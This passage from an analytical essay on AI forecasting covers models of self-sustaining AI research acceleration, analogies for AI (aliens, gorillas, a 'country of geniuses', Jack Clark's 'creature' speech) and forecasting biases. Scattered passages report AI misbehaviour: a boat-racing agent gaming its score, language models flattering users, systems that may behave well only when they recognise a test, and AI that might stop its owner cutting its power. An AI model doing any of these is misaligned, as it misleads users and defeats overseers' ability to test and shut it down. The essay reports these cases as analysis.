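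At first, all four would look similar from outside, with AI doing a growing share of the tasks. At the time of the workshop, the best models still struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could take this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software that somebody would soon fix.

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to put a number on the difference between the explosion and the fizzle. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human staff, training chips or other outside inputs. Slightly simplified, their condition is

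r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's capability index, and c is the number of points gained per unit of proportional improvement in algorithms. The measure of algorithms is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.

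They set r at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and chips have grown at roughly the same rate. They put c at about 6.5, which means that gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are about 15% better. For each round of improvement to be larger than the last, e must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that threshold, a point makes research 15% more productive, which eventually improves algorithms by another 15%, enough to gain one more point. If a point adds less than that, each round is smaller than the last.

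Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate of the actual value. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, and research needs chips too, so the effect on total research effort should be smaller.

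For researchers' productivity to rise 15% a point over the same 16 points, AI would have to make them about nine times as productive. Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold gain in the informal poll for METR's November assessment. Even if that figure is accurate, it amounts to 15% a point only if the newest model scores less than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it probably scores more.

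The comparison between 9% and 15% is much less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the highest is tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

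In a July note for METR (2026), two of the people who wrote the paper called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but we can't yet tell from the published figures which side of the line AI companies are on. The calculation is also compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, because a company can speed up considerably while it keeps adding chips and staff, and still slow down if it stops adding them.

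The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' decisions with its researchers' during AI research. The models' choices were better 50% of the time in 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing what to try next is part of what people usually mean by research taste, so this counts against the idea that AI can only carry out other people's plans. But Anthropic sells these models, and good choices at individual steps don't necessarily add up to a good research programme.

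METR's test of agents working alone gives less reason to expect an explosion. According to The Decoder, METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. Each further 1% had taken people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, with much of the time spent on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The Decoder described AI agents' contributions so far as small. The agents started from code that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone, but a self-sustaining loop would also have to keep finding gains at that stage.

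Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for a similar reason. Suppose that training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with a hundredth of the computing power it used before. The total needed falls by just under half. Improving that step further saves almost nothing, so progress slows until AI or people find a way to improve the other one.

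Even if the loop continued, it might not produce the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the answer in minutes, but remain mediocre at designing a drug trial.

Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether a system able to do all AI research could also do most other things. Some thought it obvious that it could. Others expected that each new field would need its own costly data and slow trial and error. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere will come some time after research is automated inside AI companies, and Toner and colleagues think this delay could give governments time to respond.

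## Comparing AI with aliens, other species and new countries

Greenblatt and Lifland could give their slow-thinking aliens whatever abilities suited the example, because nobody had to believe they existed. Arguing that the arrival of AI will be like the arrival of aliens is harder, because the analogy works only if real machines share the relevant features of aliens. The same is true of comparisons with gorillas and foreign countries, and of the more ordinary ones with electricity and pocket calculators.

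### How an argument by analogy works

Such an argument has three steps:

1. B has feature C.
2. A resembles B in the respects that produce C.
3. So A probably has C.

The words "that produce C" matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example of what goes wrong without them. "Is the same colour as" and "is the same length as" obey the same logical rules, so swans and line segments are alike in that respect. But it would be absurd to expect line segments of the same length to gather in groups just because swans of the same colour do.

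The economist John Maynard Keynes sorted the features of two things, A and B, into those they are known to share, those in which they are known to differ, and those of B that nobody has yet checked in A. C must be one of the unchecked features, since it is being inferred in A and is not already known. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally related to C and that the known differences include nothing essential to B. Her rules are too strict because they exclude good analogies in mathematics, which has no causal relations. In 2010, Paul Bartha instead required a clear connection in B between the shared features and C, and some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in A.

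Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is, because some similarities weaken it. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so they might also live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than Mars did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but ancient Mars is more likely to have supported life because cold makes life harder. Surface differences can also be unimportant. As the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy*, the system of relations between the parts has to match, but the parts themselves needn't be alike. So AI's lack of a spaceship doesn't rule out comparing it with aliens.

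Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to prove. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He took the similarities as a reason to investigate. Much of the trouble with analogies about AI comes from people who treat similarities as a reason to believe something when they are only a reason to investigate it.

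### Aliens due in thirty to fifty years

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls a talk he gave at a London art gallery in November 2013. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, the end of ageing and a visit from superior aliens, and chose the invention of superintelligent AI. He then asked the audience to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" was too weak a word for the reaction this would cause, and that "underwhelming" only began to describe the response to AI. In a later version of the talk, the aliens email the United Nations and receive an out-of-office reply.

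The aliens would land between 2043 and 2063, counting from the date of the talk. If the woman with the better assistant knew they were coming, she would surely mention them when describing her office in 2046.

The conclusion depends on people knowing that something far more capable than they are is on its way. In the alien case they know this from the email, but with AI they can only forecast whether and when superintelligent machines will arrive. A sceptic can therefore agree that the aliens' email would justify pandemonium and still ignore AI. This is the most damaging difference between the two cases, though a weaker form of the comparison still holds. If the woman thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligent AI by 2063, she should imagine an email with a 30% chance of being genuine, which would still call for a serious response.

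Russell himself points out that people have some say over AI that they wouldn't have over aliens. This is a reason to panic less but prepare more, because preparing does more good when people can change what arrives.

AI is also less foreign than an alien. It arrives in stages, it learned from human writing, and its developers can inspect and alter its internal workings, even if they understand only a little of what they find. These differences count against using the alien comparison to argue that AI will have incomprehensible aims, but they don't weaken Russell's complaint about the lack of preparation.

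### Gorillas and chimpanzees

According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance about ten million years ago. Humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans evolved much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. If people build a machine smarter than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position. Russell calls this the gorilla problem in his book.

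Gorillas are used as an example of how greater intelligence lets one species control another's future, but the history suggests that intelligence alone isn't enough. People had roughly modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years before they threatened every forest in Africa, and to do that they also needed farming, guns and large numbers. AI might acquire the equivalents much faster, since it can start from what people have already written down.

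The comparison with gorillas is weakest on motives. Natural selection gave people both intelligence and desires of their own, including a desire for the land gorillas live on, and nobody bred people to be useful to gorillas. AI companies, by contrast, choose which behaviour to reward. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that intelligence and agency needn't go together in machines just because they evolved together in people. It accepts that somebody will eventually build an AI that is best thought of as an individual creature, but doubts that most powerful AI will be like that. A defender of the gorilla problem could reply that one such AI would be enough to put people in the gorillas' position. That depends partly on whether people could use all the other machines to restrain it.

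The essay also argues against a version of the chimpanzee argument based on brain size. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', so in this version an AI with three times as much "brain" as a person would treat people as people treat chimpanzees. The essay's objection is that intelligence isn't a single number. Even pure mathematicians can't be ranked by ability, because each can prove theorems that others can't. Human abilities improved together as the species evolved, but those of machines may not, so there could be a long period in which people and AI each do some things better than the other.

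The essay estimates that if the hardest skill takes 10^X times as much computing power as the easiest, that period would last roughly 7X years under Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years or so. A thousandfold gap would therefore take about two decades to close. But companies have also been spending more, and the computing power used to train the largest models has lately grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same gap would close in five years. The point about uneven abilities is a good one, but how much comfort it offers depends on how fast computing power grows, which the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out.

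### A country in a data centre

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to compare AI with people. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can direct laboratory equipment through a computer and can work separately or together. He used the image mainly to argue that biology and medicine could advance very quickly. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he turned to the dangers and asked what a national security adviser should think if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027.

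The argument about medicine requires only that AI greatly increase the amount of skilled thinking, as the Duplicator would. The security argument depends on the geniuses acting together for their own ends. Advisers worry about foreign countries because they have governments and interests, and because outsiders can't turn off their power. The owner of a data centre can turn off its power, at least until the AI inside prevents it.

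If the geniuses obey the owner, a closer comparison is a company that hires 50 million brilliant people overnight. The adviser should then worry about the company, or about whichever government controls it. Amodei also discusses that danger, but the word "country" draws attention away from it.

The citizens of a real country also disagree with one another, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. A second opinion from another copy is therefore worth much less than one from another person, which makes a country of copies less useful for medicine than you would expect from its population. The security problem is also harder to judge, because if one copy has a dangerous tendency, or a reliable one, the others probably have it too.

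### Creatures and piles of clothes

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given in Berkeley in October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) compares humanity to himself as a child, when he would lie in the dark and mistake shapes for creatures. When he turned on the light, he would see a pile of clothes on a chair, or a lampshade. This time, he says, the light goes on and the creatures are real. Clark calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and warns that some people are spending large sums to persuade the public that it is just a tool.

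Clark gave two main reasons. First, developers grow AI systems more than they make them. They set up the right conditions and get something too complex for anyone to have designed. Second, Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found many more signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acted as though it knew what it was. Clark compared this to a hammer that comes off the production line and says it is a hammer.

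When Clark published the speech, he added that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is really self-aware. He finds it frightening that something so complex is happening inside these systems and that nobody can fully explain or predict it. But the weather is also complex and hard to predict, and it doesn't want anything. The word "creature" mostly adds the suggestion that AI wants things, which its unpredictability doesn't establish. Clark does think that self-aware systems will eventually consider how they would like to be designed. He grants that they don't do so today and says only that he can't rule it out, a much more modest claim than the image of a creature suggests.

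The image also leaves no room for anything between a creature and a pile of clothes. (As a record of how such fears turn out, the childhood story favours the other side, since it was always the clothes.)

The speech contains a better analogy. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI agent that they and their colleagues had trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in the middle of the course, repeatedly hitting the same target, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark argues that a language model trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness has the same problem. This analogy meets Bartha's conditions well, because training on a score that differed from what people wanted caused the boat's behaviour, and developers train language models on such scores too.

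Even so, a burning boat in a video game can't show how serious the problem will be elsewhere. *Metaphors for AI* discusses a similar comparison, between AI and genies who grant wishes too literally, and responds that engineers have long known about this kind of over-optimisation and have standard ways to limit it, such as stopping the training early. That is a reason to think the problem may be soluble, but the standard methods haven't been enough to stop language models from flattering their users.

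### Electricity, the internet, calculators and maps

Comparisons that make AI sound familiar have the same form and need the same checks.

| Comparison | Usual conclusion | Feature that carries it | Difference that most weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | AI will take decades to spread | Firms have to reorganise before a general-purpose technology pays off | Electricity needed new wires to every building, while AI uses the existing internet |
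| The internet | Daily life will change but most people will keep their jobs | People decide what to use it for | The internet mostly carries work that people have done, while AI can do the work |
| A calculator | Superhuman ability is harmless | It beats people at a task and has no aims | It does one kind of task, and only when somebody presses the keys |
| A map application | AI will do what its makers intended | It is software made by engineers | Engineers specified how the application should work, while a model's behaviour comes mostly from training |

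Electricity is the best of these comparisons. The electrification of the United States took from about 1880 to 1950, partly because it needed wires and partly because owners had to redesign their factories. AI doesn't need those wires, but an insurance company may still need years to reorganise its work around machines that write reports. So the comparison supports expecting some delay, though not seventy years. People who argue that AI is a normal technology have more detailed reasons for expecting it to spread slowly.

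Electricity is also the same whoever generates it, but two AI models can give different diagnoses from the same scan, so a hospital might sensibly consult a second model.

The worst comparison is with the calculator. Russell's list of bad arguments he has heard includes the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. This refutes the claim that every superhuman ability is dangerous, which hardly anyone believes.

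The history of the word "computer", told in *Metaphors for AI*, is more instructive. From the 1700s a computer was a person who did calculations for a living. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, yet NASA still needed human ones into the 1960s. The machines eventually eliminated the job, but that was a tiny part of their effect on work. Someone in 1950 who reasoned from the machine's name would have predicted that some human computers would lose their jobs, and missed almost all the other effects. "Assistant" is also a job title, and the woman may be reasoning from it in the same way when she pictures her office.

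### Whether to give analogies up

In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who discuss the risks of AI should largely stop relying on analogies. He objected that comparisons with aliens or animals leave listeners with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, as if the speaker had a model of it, though he accepted using analogies to explain an idea. A model sets out which causes lead to which behaviour, so a critic can find the faulty step, but an analogy can give the same feeling of understanding without any steps to check.

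Barnett also thought that people choose comparisons for the feelings they produce. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, had repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could tear its owner's face off as an adult. He asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever.

Barnett then offered his own picture, which he said was not an argument. In it, people build AIs to fill human roles, train them on human writing and inspect the results, and the AIs live among them as helpers and even friends. A critic answered that Barnett had called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends without giving a model or any concrete predictions, so he was doing what he complained about. That is a fair criticism of his forecast, but it doesn't refute his complaint about everyone else's analogies.

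Another reply accepted that analogies are weak evidence and that a model or a good reference class (a set of past cases that supplies a base rate) should outweigh them. But a reference class differs from an analogy only in degree, because it is an analogy that nobody disputes. If two people keep proposing different classes, they are trading analogies. The same reply recommended answering an analogy with an opposing one and then discussing which is closer.

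Comparing AI systems with chimpanzees and retrievers gives researchers a question they can investigate, though it doesn't answer it. People can raise either animal with great kindness, but they have bred dogs for temperament over thousands of generations, whereas growing up in a human home doesn't change what a chimpanzee inherits. The question for AI is whether training changes what a system is disposed to do in unfamiliar situations, or only how it acts in situations like those it was trained on. Developers do select AI systems for helpfulness, which is a reason to think they are more like retrievers. Signs of situational awareness are a reason for caution, because a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

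Barnett conceded that the chimpanzee example works if the aim is only to show that badly behaved AI is logically possible. One violent chimpanzee that was raised with care refutes the claim that nothing raised that way could ever turn on its keepers. The chimpanzee doesn't have to resemble AI, because the claim covers chimpanzees too. Similarly, a human brain refutes the claim that no physical object could do skilled work on 20 watts, though it doesn't show when anyone will build another. These examples are much stronger than analogies because they serve mainly as counterexamples.

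Barnett seems to be right about how likely something is. Nobody could get a probability from the comparison with gorillas, and the comparison with aliens produced one only after the woman had supplied it herself.

### Metaphors in law and policy

Comparisons can have large effects even when they are weak arguments. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity", and traces how such comparisons influence what people invent, study and regulate. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and philosophers rejected its comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers purely as "tools to think with", and their Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI"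 until 1987. It is hard to know how much the metaphor contributed to this, because the campaign was also anti-American and the state could discourage a field in other ways.

Analogies have a more direct effect in court, where judges often use them to extend old rules to new cases. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others countered that a generator is more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work of art, in which case training it might be lawful. In the United States, if courts see a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its owner might get some of the legal protection that websites have for other people's words. If they see it as the creator of its answers, the owner could be liable for them.

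Maas holds that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. But the collage metaphor can be wrong, because the argument depends on whether an image generator stores copies of its training pictures, which is a question of fact. Maas gives better advice when he suggests asking what a metaphor hides, what other metaphors people could have chosen for the same feature, and which regulations each would lead people to favour.

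There is some experimental evidence that metaphors change opinions, but less than the people who coin them seem to assume. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Most readers favoured law and order either way. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran similar experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and found no effect of the metaphor.

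Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues tested metaphors for AI itself in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). In their study, 260 people worked with what they believed was a chatbot but was really a hidden person. The researchers varied only the description, leading some people to expect something like a toddler and others something like a trained professional. People liked the chatbot more when the description led them to expect less. In a further study, though, descriptions that promised more competence made people more eager to try it. Both results concern a product that people could try, but voters will have to judge a human-level machine before they can try one.

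## Why people picture the future as the present

People who have to judge a machine before they can try it will mostly rely on what they know of the present. This becomes a mistake when they predict a future closer to today than the evidence warrants.

Psychologists have several explanations for why people might picture the future as the present, and writers on AI often treat them as one. Similar confusion exists outside AI. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) note that researchers have identified over 200 behavioural biases, that some are the same bias under different names, and that the mental processes behind them are often unclear. But the explanations that matter here concern different things, as the example of the woman with the better assistant can illustrate.

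| Name | What it affects | How it might look in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Absurdity heuristic | How likely something seems | She gives an office without report writers almost no chance because it sounds mad |
| Status quo bias | What people choose | She votes against buying the machines because people write the reports now |
| Normalcy bias | How people react to a warning | Her firm announces that it is closing her department, and she assumes it will blow over |
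| Projection bias | What people think they will want | She is sure she will always want a human doctor, because she wants one today |
| End-of-history illusion | How much people expect to change | She says she changed a lot in the past ten years and will change little in the next ten |
| Exponential growth bias | Estimates of a growing quantity | She hears that the machines' output doubles every year and expects it to be 20 times as large in ten years, when it would be about 1,000 times |
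| Changing one thing | What an imagined case contains | She puts a new machine on her desk and leaves the rest of the world alone |

Status quo bias is strictly a preference for keeping things as they are. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, who named it in 1988, asked people how they would invest an imaginary inheritance. People were more likely to choose an investment if they were told the money was already in it. Someone can have this preference and still be an excellent forecaster. They may fully expect machines to write reports by 2046 and still oppose the change. If enough managers and voters share this preference, they will slow the adoption of the machines, so other people's status quo bias is a sound reason to expect some continuity.

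The concept of normalcy bias comes from research on disasters. A hotel guest who hears a fire alarm and decides it must be a test is explaining away specific evidence of danger. Forecasts about AI are rarely like a fire alarm, because they concern events years ahead and experts disagree about them. Someone who ignores such a forecast may be making a mistake, but research on fires and floods doesn't help much in identifying what that mistake is.

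Projection bias concerns tastes. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described it in 2003 with a simple equation:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value later + α × value now

If α is 0, people predict their future tastes perfectly, and if α is 1, they assume their tastes will never change. The standard example is a hungry shopper who buys too much food for the week ahead, when she will mostly not be hungry. Suppose the woman would pay $100 today to see a human doctor instead of a machine, but would pay only $20 after ten years of good machine doctors. If α is 0.5, she predicts that she would pay $60, so she correctly expects the amount to fall but underestimates by how much.

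### When sounding absurd is a good reason

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating what sounds bizarre as improbable or impossible. It usually works, as when people doubt a story about an object falling upward, since most objects don't. But helium balloons do rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky has tried to explain when such exceptions are predictable, and Scott Alexander quotes his answer in the Astral Codex Ten post *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*.

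Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which the useful rule becomes a bias. One is when people know the underlying law. Anyone who can calculate how fast the balloon will rise should trust the calculation, however odd the result looks. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic, which they called absurd. (Engineers did it two years later.)

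Another case is when people have abstract evidence that should outweigh a surface rule, even if they can't calculate anything. Yudkowsky's example is someone who refuses to believe studies in which extra spending on medicine made no difference to health, because everybody knows that medicine cures people. The example illustrates the point whether or not he is right about the studies.

The heuristic also fails when the surface of things changes too much over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal over fifty years. He adds that it doesn't make everything possible, since none of the twentieth century's "absurd" events broke the law of conservation of energy. (A physicist of 1850 might have thought that a nuclear reactor did.)

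The woman would have trouble applying this. She knows no law that would let her calculate who will write insurance reports in 2046, and the measurements of AI she has seen mostly concern programming. That leaves the possibility that the surface rules of office life won't last twenty years. But she is trying to find out whether they will last, so she can't use the answer to decide how far to trust her instincts.

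Yudkowsky also claims that over the past few centuries people who cried "absurd" did worse than they would have done by saying "I don't know". Suppose someone gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance and is scored with the standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her penalty is 0.01 each time a prediction fails and 4.6 each time one comes true. If she had said "I don't know", meaning 50%, her penalty would have been 0.69 every time. So she does worse by crying "absurd" only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true. Yudkowsky doesn't give a count of how many did. For absurd predictions in general, 15% seems much too high, though it might not be for the ones that well-informed people have made in earnest.

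Alexander's difficulty is deciding when to look further. After he made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan that included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, a reader objected that his main argument was that it sounded absurd. Alexander replied that every argument relies at some point on dismissing a possibility as absurd. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build for a tenth of what everyone else pays. He could check that against the prices of other Saudi projects, but then he would be assuming that nobody in Saudi Arabia has a secret new construction technology. It would be closed-minded never to question such assumptions, but someone who questioned all of them would never reach a conclusion.

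Yudkowsky thinks it is fine, in a conversation, to stop at the first point where the other person agrees that something is absurd. Someone thinking alone has nobody to tell her where to stop. His conditions help once somebody has given her the relevant facts, but they don't help her decide when to look for them.

Alexander offers some partial answers, which he considers mediocre. People can keep score of their predictions to see whether they dismiss things too early, look again when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally investigate something they feel certain about. They can also ask why an idea has come up at all. Nobody needs to spend long on the possibility that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing suggested that number over any other. But Neom came up because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it, so Alexander felt he had to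 explain why it would spend that much on an absurd project. He decided that the king was a megalomaniac and that people were afraid to contradict him.

The idea of an office without report writers comes up because people who build AI say something like it is possible. The woman could argue that they say this because they need to impress investors, and that is probably part of the reason. But she could invent a motive for anybody, and Alexander himself says he hates this style of argument and that it always fails. It is weakest when people with different interests, such as AI companies and their harshest critics, agree about what the machines will be able to do.

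### Whether people expect to stay the same

The data for the end-of-history illusion are much better than for most of these ideas. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people about how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten.

For the study of personality, the researchers recruited 7,519 adults through a television show's website. Everyone filled in a ten-item questionnaire to describe themselves as they were that day. Some then filled it in as they would have done ten years earlier, and the others as they thought they would in ten years' time. The researchers compared 18-year-olds looking forward with 28-year-olds looking back, 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds, and so on, so both groups in each comparison were describing the same decade of life. The people looking forward expected less change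 than the people looking back remembered. Further studies found the same for values, such as how much people cared about success or security, and for preferences, such as favourite food. The effect was fairly small for personality and preferences (standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.19) and larger for values (0.46).

Quoidbach and colleagues checked whether people might predict their future selves quite well, with the older group misremembering and exaggerating how different they used to be. They used a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults in the mid-1990s and again about ten years later, and calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed. A higher number means less change. Agreement was 0.52 for the people the survey had followed. In their own study, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality.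 So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change and to predict too little.

This answer to the objection is good but incomplete. The survey used a different personality questionnaire from the new study, as the psychology writer Christian Jarrett complained in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013). It also measured people on two occasions, so a bad mood or a careless answer on either day would count as change. In the new study, participants described both selves in one sitting. Real change was therefore probably smaller than 0.52 suggests, and people may have exaggerated their past changes after all.

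Quoidbach and colleagues' second answer was to ask about things that people are unlikely to misremember. They asked 7,130 adults about five preferences, including the name of their best friend. People looking back reported more changes than people looking forward expected. It is hard to believe that people of all ages falsely remember changing best friends.

Jarrett's more serious complaint concerns people who expect to change but don't know in which direction. Suppose a man scores 5 for extraversion and is certain that in ten years he will score either 4 or 6, with equal chances. If he has to name one number, 5 is a sensible choice. The researchers would then record that he expects no change, although he is sure he will change by one point. A population of such people would appear to have the illusion even though nobody had made a mistake.

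The question about best friends and favourite foods has a similar flaw. If a woman thinks each of her five preferences has a 40% chance of changing, her best answer to each question is "the same", because that is the more likely outcome. Her five answers would then add up to a prediction of no changes, even though she expects two on average.

To address the problem of direction, the researchers asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, without asking in what way. People still expected less change than others remembered. This helps a good deal, but the question is too vague for anyone to compare the answers with real change, and the objection about memory still applies.

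In a final experiment with 170 people, some said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said what they would pay to see a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The first group averaged $129 and the second $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. That also counts as projection bias, so it is a fair example of the overlapping names that Roy-Stang and Davies complain about. Jarrett thought the comparison was unfair because people may have heard disappointing later albums by their old favourite band, but can still hope for good ones from their current favourite.

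The best test would be to record people's predictions and check them later. Harris and Busseri came close to this in 2019 using the same American survey, in which people also rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. The same people rated their satisfaction again nine years later. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) report that 36% of the 2,390 people had expected too little change, 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much. They concluded that the illusion describes only a substantial minority of people.

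Quoidbach and colleagues replied with their own analysis, which found that people had, on average, expected less change than they experienced, especially from their forties to their early seventies. Busseri and Harris repeated the calculation and agreed with the numbers. People had predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and experienced 0.97. But Busseri and Harris argued that ignoring direction hides the more interesting mistake. People in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected life to improve more than it did, and people in their seventies had expected it to worsen more than it did.

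Both analyses can be correct. If someone expects to go from 6 to 8 but drops to 4, she got the size of the change right but the direction wrong, so her prediction was off by four points. Quoidbach and colleagues define the illusion by the size of the change, and the data somewhat support them, since more people expected too little change than too much. But the average gap is 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that gap could come from people who sensibly predicted no change because they couldn't guess the direction, and some from the noise in anyone's answer to a single question. The original paper also didn't study life satisfaction. It seems most likely that the tendency is real but modest.

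Jarrett asked whether the effect would extend to predictions about other people or about human culture. SciTechDaily reports that the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven thinks it doesn't extend to other people, whom we do expect to change. If he is right, the finding gives little reason to think that people underestimate social change, because society consists almost entirely of other people. Someone can believe that they have finished changing and still expect their children to live in a very different world.

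In *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, Bellemare (2013) welcomed the study as strong evidence for an idea from his blog about chronocentrism, the belief that one's own time is special. On the blog, he also warns about people who think a world of seven billion has crossed a threshold into permanent famine. Those people expect far too much change. If the same experiment can support claims that people expect too little social change and that they expect too much, it probably isn't strong evidence for either.

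Expectations about society also vary more than they would if the cause were a fixed quirk of the mind, and some people have pictured a future very different from their present. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes thought his generation's grandchildren might work fifteen hours a week. Around the time of the first moon landing, more than 90,000 people joined the airline Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon.

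The finding applies best to forecasts that depend on taste. When the woman says that nobody will ever want a machine doctor, she is probably relying on her own wishes, which the experiments suggest she will misjudge. Her forecast that hospitals will be slow to buy the machines doesn't depend on her wishes, so the experiments don't count against it.

### Numbers that grow by a constant percentage

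An index had values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. What will it be five years after the last year?

The answer, if the pattern continues, is 22,026, because each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the early experiments with such series in 1975, using an invented index of pollution, and found that people's answers were far too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, which Wagenaar published with Timmers in 1978, summarises the pattern. If the real series grows each year by a factor of e^b, people behave as if the factor were

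α × e^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the example b is 1, so the true factor is e, or about 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the factor that people use is only 1.22. Multiplying 148 by 1.22 five times gives about 400. As the title of the 1978 paper has it, showing people more of the series doesn't help.

People judge exponential growth more accurately when the numbers are inverted so that they fall instead of rise. In 1977, Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* compared a rising series with a falling one that starts at 22,026 and drops to 403 after four years. Five years later it should be at 3, which most people find much easier to believe than the equivalent rise. They found that falling series considerably reduced the error, and that about a quarter of people matched the correct answer when they saw the data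 as numbers. So people may get a better sense of AI's progress from hearing how fast the price of a given ability is falling than from hearing how much more ability a dollar buys.

The right answer for pollution may not have been 22,026. A person who knows about factories might expect someone to close some of them before pollution rose another 150-fold. *Intuition and exponential growth*, a more recent paper on the bias, acknowledges that exponential models fit real processes "at least for some periods of time". Some people in the 1975 experiments may have doubted the premise, in which case a low answer would be reasonable.

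That excuse doesn't apply to events that have already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a March 2020 study that asked people to estimate how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Although the figures had been on the news every day, the average estimates formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

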